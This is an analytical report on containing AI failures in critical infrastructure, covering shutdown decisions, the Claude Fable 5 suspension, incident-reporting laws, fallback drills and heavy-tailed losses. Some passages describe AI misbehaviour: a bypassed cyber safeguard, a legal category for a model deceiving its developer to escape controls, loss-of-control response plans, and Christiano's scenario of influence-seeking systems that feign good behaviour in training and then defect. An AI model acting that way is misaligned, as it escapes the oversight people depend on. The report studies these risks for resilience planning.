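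Losing a skill is sometimes acceptable. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors can give more attention to the rest, such as inspecting blind spots. According to the paper, this is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong.

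### When stopping the AI does harm

An operator who suspects a fault has to decide whether to stop the AI before knowing whether the alarm is real. On average, stopping is worthwhile if:

chance that the alarm is real × harm that stopping would prevent > cost of stopping

A weak fallback delays the decision to stop a faulty system and makes stopping it more expensive. Suppose a fault in a grid company's AI assistant would cost €1 million if it continued. If staff can easily work without the assistant, stopping it costs €50,000, so they should stop it when an alarm has more than a 5% chance of being real. If they have come to depend on it and stopping costs €400,000, the threshold rises to 40%. Becoming that certain takes time, and the fault continues in the meantime.

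Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies similar reasoning to the extreme case of AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. He sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 responses affect at most a single facility, such as a data centre. Class 1 responses restrict networks, groups of data centres or robots. Class 2 responses shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He argues that leaders would be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they knew that society could survive it, so secure food, medicine and power supplies would also make AI easier to contain.

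For accidental failures, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic limits that stop a system quickly and allow a quick restart, like the pause that halted the Flash Crash. If the circuit breaker fails, he wants the system to disconnect by default. That is sensible for an AI agent that writes code, but less clearly right for a system that keeps a water plant or a hospital running, where disconnection is safe only if something else takes over. Similarly, a robotaxi that stops wherever it is can block an ambulance.

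If the fault is not urgent, an operator can withdraw the AI one site at a time and move experienced staff to each site in turn. The faulty system then runs for longer, but fewer sites rely on a fallback at once. Restarting also needs care. Gruetzemacher points out that responders who lift restrictions before removing the threat return to where they began. A hospital that restarts the same version of a faulty model would have the same problem. He suggests bringing systems back in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them.

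### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that took two of Anthropic's most capable models out of use three days after their release. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the model for general customers. The other model, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

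Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. This turned an order restricting some users into a worldwide shutdown. The order took effect immediately. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply, though no other report confirms this.

The government approved Mythos 5 for selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. It came back with a stricter filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects legitimate programming requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user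 receives a notice.

The order covered only the two new models, so most customers could presumably return to the ones they had used the week before. Few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. The same order a year later could have done far more damage, because companies would have built their work around the model and might have stopped maintaining alternatives.

Backup arrangements would not necessarily have helped. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who calls access to such models "conditional infrastructure" and notes that buying one model through several cloud companies offers no protection when a government acts against the model's developer. A customer would need a model from another developer, or a way to work without any model.

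The safety benefit of the suspension is disputed. Anthropic says that less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same software flaws, and that blocking Fable 5 therefore deprived attackers of little capability. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but US Commerce Department researchers also tested the old and new safeguards.

An earlier suspension lasted longer. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 because of action by the country's data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky first compared about 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by around half for two working days, then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block also rose, so some programmers probably kept using ChatGPT. Their later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers found that less experienced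 programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. At the time of the block, ChatGPT was only four months old, and programmers had many other sources of help.

### Who detects a failure and who can stop it

When an organisation rents an AI system, usually no single party has all the information and authority needed to respond to a failure. A hospital can see that patients are receiving strange advice and can disconnect itself, but only the vendor can inspect the model or withdraw it from every customer. The Future Society reports that contracts often prevent each side from seeing the other's data, so neither can trace the fault and each can plausibly blame the other.

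The organisation should therefore settle three things in advance:

- Which signs of trouble staff and the vendor will each watch for, and how they will alert each other.
- Who can stop the system on every shift, including at night, without first finding a manager.
- Whom to tell straight away, starting with people who may be acting on the system's output.

The EU's AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems. People who oversee such a system must be able to stop it safely. An organisation that uses one must suspend it if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and must tell the provider and the authorities. The organisation may still have no way to work without the system.

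The larger gap is a lack of practice. According to The Future Society, many organisations have response plans they have never tested, whereas aviation and nuclear power hold regular compulsory exercises. It recommends that governments make companies demonstrate their response before they release a high-risk system, and that emergency powers have clear thresholds and a named leader, because confusion over who is in charge wastes time. Some participating experts considered such requirements speculative and burdensome, and preferred to build capacity as real incidents showed the need. The report presents experts' opinions and does not include measurements of how long responses take.

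Governments' specialists in the most capable models mostly work at AI safety institutes, which cannot order a company to do anything. Regulators can give such orders, but often lack the expertise to judge when they should. Gruetzemacher's framework does not help them judge, because it leaves out how to detect and confirm a loss of control. Yet its most drastic measures require extremely high confidence, which he accepts may be impossible to reach quickly.

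### Reporting laws

The laws on reporting AI incidents differ in who must report and how fast. In the American laws, frontier developers are companies that train models using the most computation.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
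| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that serve as safety components in power, water or road traffic, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the duties apply only where companies adopt them voluntarily or other laws impose similar ones.

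SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with a model's internal parameters that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues note that only the deception category applies before anyone has been harmed.

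They also give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people, which would fall below both catastrophic thresholds in California's SB 53. The law has no rule for adding up smaller incidents, whereas EU rules require financial firms to count together computer failures that share a cause.

Reporting an incident rarely shortens it, because a company that reports within 15 days will usually have restored its service long before. Reporting helps others who use the same system. If a faulty update affects one more customer each day, a warning after two days comes too late for two customers, and a warning after 15 days comes too late for 15. More customers are affected if the authority does not pass the warning on immediately. An operator who finds a fault in a widely used system should therefore contact the vendor and other users directly.

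Other industries use voluntary reports as well as compulsory ones. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine industries and found that few reporting systems are meant for both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report their mistakes voluntarily. The FAA has at least eight separate voluntary programmes for pilots, controllers, technicians and other staff. But Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They recommend combining compulsory, voluntary and public reports, with an independent board to investigate the most significant cases.

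### Timed drills without AI

An operator can measure its fallback by switching the AI off on purpose and timing what happens. The first tests should be run in a simulator or during a quiet period, with staff ready to turn the system back on.

| Drill | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Unannounced alarm at night | Minutes until someone with authority stops the AI, and until the equipment is safe |
| Full shift without AI | Share of normal work that staff complete each hour, and their errors |
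| Exercise of a day or longer | When staff, batteries, supplies or paper forms run out |
| Restart from backups | Hours until normal service, and days until staff clear the backlog |
| Calls to the vendor, regulator and other users | How long each takes to reach someone who can act |

Staff should also work without other AI tools during the drill. Otherwise they may replace the official assistant with a chatbot that runs on the same model, and the operator won't learn how staff would cope if that model failed.

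The length of the drill should reflect the failure it represents. A four-hour drill without AI would have covered each of the main outages on 3 September 2026, but not the 18-day suspension of Fable 5. Few operators can run an 18-day drill. They can instead measure how much work staff complete on each day of a shorter drill and use that to calculate the backlog from a longer failure, though this will miss some of the effects of exhaustion.

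Everyone who might be on duty needs practice. A control room with five shift teams that holds one drill a quarter will test each team only once every 15 months. If every drill is held on a weekday morning, the operator won't learn how the night shift would cope.

In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. The separate records matter because a combined average can hold steady while unaided skill declines. Hospitals would need to pool cases, because detecting a fall as large as the Polish one with reasonable confidence takes about 800 colonoscopies before and 800 after, far more than one doctor would perform in a few drills.

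Patients can also get worse care when doctors practise without AI. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found more polyps with the software, so they might do better to practise without it in simulation or with a senior colleague watching. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with it, which suggests that they could practise without it on ordinary patients with little effect on care.

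An organisation can use the drill results to decide how far to depend on the AI. If staff can complete only 40% of the normal work without it, managers can decide in advance which 40% to do first. They can also keep more trained staff, or delay the next expansion of the AI until staff do better in a repeat drill.

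## How the severity of incidents could change

AI systems could fail less often in future and still cause worse incidents than any so far. The argument for expecting this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Containment is the main reason past harm stayed small.
2. Embedding weakens containment, because organisations give AI more access and lose their fallbacks.
3. New safeguards will not arrive fast enough to replace the old ones.
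4. The worst incidents will therefore grow.

### Testing the premises

The claim that containment limited past failures is only partly right. Limited access and slack did bound the failures at PocketOS and Amazon, but low stakes also helped, and containment did little to protect the people harmed by MiDAS and Robodebt. Near-miss reports could disprove the claim by showing that most failures ended harmlessly without any person, limit or backup stopping them. But that would not be very reassuring, because most of the other explanations, such as low-stakes uses and weak capability, also imply that incidents will get worse, and if the explanation is luck, a severe incident could happen at any time.

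The evidence that embedding weakens containment is stronger for organisations than for individuals. A company that has closed its old system cannot go back to it, whereas the two colonoscopy studies disagree about whether doctors lose skill. Embedding can also help containment, because staff who use a tool every day learn how it fails and managers have more reason to monitor it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. Repeated drills could refute the claim that embedding weakens containment if they showed that operators can stop the AI and work by hand as quickly after five years of using it as after one.

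Several sources support the claim that safeguards will lag. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that leading developers' policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how institutions would coordinate a response. The paper's explanation is that a few organisations would have to pay for preparations that benefit everyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that AI agents are spreading quickly but generally lack standard safety practices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current techniques reduce failure rates but cannot yet ensure the reliability that critical uses require.

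New safeguards do appear, such as the trading pauses that followed the Flash Crash and the 48-hour deletion delay that Railway extended after the PocketOS incident. Both came after the harm, so they protect better against a repeat than against a new kind of failure.

Safeguards can also lag behind AI and still be good enough. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's ability to control them, but they note that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. A relay that cuts the power to an overheating pump works no matter how capable the AI becomes. The premise would be false if the time from fault to containment stayed short as use of AI grew.

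Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because failures could become so rare that the worst one in a decade is milder than before. The conclusion could also be true even if the premises are false, since wider use gives AI more chances to fail badly.

### What a clean record can prove

No publicly known AI failure has blacked out a country, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 100 power companies each use an AI system for ten years without a disaster, and we treat each company's year as one trial. That makes 1,000 trials. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance *p* of a disaster, the chance of a clean record over *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

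(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

For 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the chance of a disaster is 0.3%, or one in about 333 trials. The true chance could be zero, but the record cannot rule out 0.3%. If 10,000 similar companies adopted the system, a 0.3% chance would mean 30 disasters a year.

Showing that a risk is very low can take an impractically long operating record. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Showing that a system meets this target from its record alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, so regulators also have to examine the design.

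The bound no longer applies when exposure changes. Suppose that in the original 1,000 trials, a reviewer caught 95% of the errors that would have caused a disaster. Only one dangerous error in 20 got through, so a 0.3% bound on disasters implies a 6% bound on dangerous errors. If the companies remove the reviewer, the chance of a disaster could be as high as 6%, which is 20 times the original bound.

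It also fails when the trials are not independent. If all 100 companies used the same model, a fault that affects them all at once had only ten chances to appear, one per year. The exact upper bound on the probability of such a fault is 26% a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk. A sound estimate needs either a set of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and they believe AI catastrophes have neither. The same objection applies to treating a record of mild incidents as proof that AI is safe in new settings.

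### Heavy tails

A record of mild incidents is especially misleading when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. A blackout can easily be ten times as large as the average one, whereas people's heights are not heavy-tailed, because nobody is ten times as tall as average. A common model is the power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is proportional to 1 / *x*^α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

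If α is above 1 and the power law covers all losses, the largest 1% of events account for 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of total losses. When the number of events grows tenfold, the largest loss is typically 10^(1/α) times as big.

| α | Share of total loss from the largest 1% of events | Growth of the largest event when events increase tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2 times |
| 2 | 10% | 3 times |
| 1.3 | 35% | 6 times |
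| 1.1 | 66% | 8 times |

Blackouts appear to have a heavy tail. *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) analysed 211 US blackouts between 1984 and 2002, and its estimate for the larger ones is equivalent to an α of about 1.3. The largest blackout cut off about 7.5 million customers, roughly 14% of the total for all 211. The estimate is uncertain because few of the blackouts were large, and other heavy-tailed curves fit the data about as well.

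Data breaches may be even more extreme. Maillart and Sornette (2010) estimated an α of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data each breach exposed. When α is below 1, the average never settles at a fixed value, because sooner or later a breach is large enough to raise it again. In practice, the world's population limits how large a breach can be.

There are too few severe AI incidents, and their records are too uneven, to make a similar estimate. But if AI losses resemble blackouts, ten times as many failures would make the worst one about six times as large, even if containment stayed just as good. A new record loss would therefore not prove that containment had weakened. Investigators could check by measuring the share of failures that affect more than, say, 100,000 people, which should stay about the same if only the number of failures has grown.

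### Better on average, worse at worst

Suppose a grid company has ten outages a year that cost €1 million each. It installs an AI system that cuts them to one a year but adds a 2% yearly chance of a failure costing €200 million. The expected yearly cost falls from €10 million to €5 million, while the worst loss from a single event grows 200-fold. There is an 82% chance that the large failure will not happen in the first ten years. If it doesn't, the company's accounts for those years would show a 90% fall in outage costs without reflecting the new risk.

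Standard AI tests can miss a change like this because they usually measure only how often a system succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks for AI agents. Accuracy rose considerably over that time, but their overall measure of reliability improved only slightly.

One part of that measure is consistency. The researchers ran each task five times and scored it (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that the agent always fails scores 1, the same as one it always completes, while a task it completes four times out of five scores 0.36. Predictable failures are easier to contain because an operator can keep an agent away from tasks that it always fails. An agent that fails unpredictably may pass a test and later make a serious mistake on the same task.

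Their safety score shows how an average can conceal severity:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of violations)

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. The safety score is 1 minus the average severity of violations per task, where a mild violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, always mildly, scores 0.975, while one that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, always severely, scores 0.98 despite doing more harm at its worst.

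These results do not show that the worst case is getting worse. The newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. But the safety test used only 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. If an agent completed each task five times without a severe violation, and we treated the 130 runs as independent, its true rate of severe violations could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

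Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent perform poorly in cascading failures and in crises outside their training assumptions. If so, AI would improve the performance of infrastructure more on ordinary days than in an emergency.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In 2019, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, described an extreme version of this danger. In his scenario, companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems they do not fully understand. Some of these systems have learned to seek influence, since behaving well in training is one way to gain it. When individual systems fail, people repair the damage, but eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together.

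A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then pushes a few systems into conditions unlike their training. Their failures create strange conditions for other systems, which fail in turn. The influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating with people, and people can't get rid of them afterwards.

Christiano also worried that people might deal with small failures so well that they never get a medium-sized warning. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence against this, since it was serious enough for OpenAI to pause part of its training. But a two-week pause does not show that the company learned enough from the attack.

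In this scenario, shared faults and lost fallbacks could spread failures even if no AI had goals of its own. The claim that society could never recover is harder to support. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and in different circumstances, so some could adapt even to an unprecedented global disaster. Evidence of severe disruption therefore does not show that a collapse would be permanent. All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, for example, but operators restored it within a day.

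Influence-seeking AI is also the most speculative part. One objection is that the most influential systems would have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they would have reason to restrain the others. Christiano himself thought it more likely than not that people would avoid such a catastrophe.

### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that dangerous dependence will take decades to develop, if it develops at all, because organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes can have serious consequences. They had earlier compiled about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk that someone will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

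They attribute the delay largely to safety. Epic's model for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The model was much less useful for warning doctors about patients they had not yet diagnosed. Mistakes like this are hard to find in complex models, so careful buyers wait to adopt them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely let them crash on real roads as often as needed to learn from the failures.

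Narayanan and Kapoor also think the costs of accidents fall mainly on the places that allow them, which gives local regulators a reason to act. Cruise lost its permits and market position after its accident, while the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead. They compare AI accidents with nuclear power accidents, which caused a public backlash that held the industry back in many countries.

This is good evidence against a sudden, general handover of infrastructure to AI. But adoption can be fast, as when the FAA expanded SMART from one region to the whole country in 50 days, although only in an advisory role. Harm also spreads further when many places rely on the same supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem, comparing dependence on a few AI models with the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a single worm could infect machines worldwide.

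Slow adoption offers less protection against attackers. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. They expect poorly defended hospitals, schools and power grids to be at real risk. The rush to patch software in 2026 also put pressure on operators who had not adopted AI.

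They favour building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events, and help for hospitals and power companies to find their own security flaws. They consider this safer than relying on restrictions on powerful models, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones and a single leak could defeat the restrictions.

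However, Kapoor and Narayanan also call the US government's investment in resilience "underwhelming", because resilience requires many agencies and organisations to cooperate. Two leading sceptics of sudden AI catastrophe therefore accept something close to the premise that new safeguards will lag. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also argues for resilience, on economic grounds. He expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so AI's value to a country will depend on the benefits left after it has paid for accidents and misuse.

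### Why insurers worry about accumulation

Insurers can cover large losses if the losses come from different customers at different times. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance each year of making a €1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and rarely more than 130, so reserves of €130 million would nearly always be enough.

If one failure in ten instead struck every customer at once, the expected cost would still be €100 million a year, but there would be a 0.1% yearly chance of claims worth €10 billion, 77 times the reserves. Insurers call this build-up of linked losses "accumulation".

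Insurers can exclude the risk from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the loss with the insured company or its victims. Exclusions are weak evidence that severe incidents are likely, since insurers may exclude a risk simply because they lack the data to price it.

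*Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), by the insurer Allianz Commercial, reports an estimate by the insurance market Lloyd's that a hypothetical major global cyberattack could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. In Allianz Commercial's survey of more than 3,000 risk specialists, 47% considered a global internet outage a plausible extreme event within five years. The company treats the CrowdStrike failure and the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services as near misses for such an event and warns of dependence on a few technology companies. Neither the estimate nor the survey isolates AI's contribution.

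### Gartner's prediction for 2028

The most specific forecast is from Gartner (2026), a research and consulting company, which expects a misconfigured AI system to shut down critical national infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It suggests the cause could be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". In its example, a model misclassifies electricity demand as a sign of instability and disconnects whole regions.

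The mechanism is plausible, but the prediction is hard to assess. Gartner gave no probability in its announcement and did not define a shutdown, so it is unclear whether a one-hour regional blackout would count. CybersecAsia points out that the prediction appeared in a press release rather than a study that fully explained its method, and that companies selling security products can easily amplify such claims.

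CybersecAsia also reports criticism that the prediction overstates AI's role. Much of the damage often comes from poorly separated networks and software accounts with too much access, as it did with the token at PocketOS. In 2021, the operators of the Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline, shut it down as a precaution after ransomware hit their business computers. Neither AI nor a fault in the pipeline's controls caused the shutdown.

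Gartner's example assumes that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. In Texas, conventional software still does the balancing, and AI mainly supplies forecasts. The prediction could come true in a country whose grid relies more on AI, but Gartner does not name one. Its recommendations are sounder than its forecast, and include testing changes on a detailed simulation of the equipment and making them easy to reverse.

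### Three possible futures

The following comparison uses only invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning and is not a forecast. In it, 100 operators each serve 50,000 people. Loss is the number of people affected multiplied by the hours they go without service.

| Future | Frequency | Reach | Duration | Average yearly loss | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory use with fallback | 20 failures a year | 50,000 people | 2 hours | 2 million person-hours | 100,000 person-hours |
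| Wide use of shared models, with fallback | 5 local failures a year, and one shared failure every 20 years | 50,000 people, or 5 million | 2 hours, or 6 | 2 million person-hours | 30 million person-hours |
| Control roles without fallback, on separate systems | 1 failure a year | 50,000 people | 40 hours | 2 million person-hours | 2 million person-hours |

When AI is only an adviser, failures are fairly common because tired or hurried staff sometimes accept bad advice. Each failure stays small because it affects one operator, whose staff can return to manual work.

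When operators share models, local failures are less common, but occasionally a long failure hits every operator. There is a 60% chance of ten years without a shared failure, and during that time shared models would look four times as safe as advisory use.

Failures are rarest in control roles, because a good AI system avoids many human mistakes. But when a failure does happen, the operator has no fallback and must wait for a repair. The loss is severe for the people affected but limited to that operator's customers.

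The average yearly loss is the same in all three futures, but the largest single loss can be up to 300 times greater in one than in another. Sectors may move towards different futures, since power companies mostly use AI for advice while banks already let it block payments.

A sector could also use shared models in control roles with no fallback. A shared failure would then cut off 5 million people for 40 hours, a loss of 200 million person-hours. That is 100 times the largest loss with separate systems and nearly seven times the largest loss with shared models and a working fallback. The repair might also take longer than 40 hours, because the vendor would have to help 100 operators instead of one.
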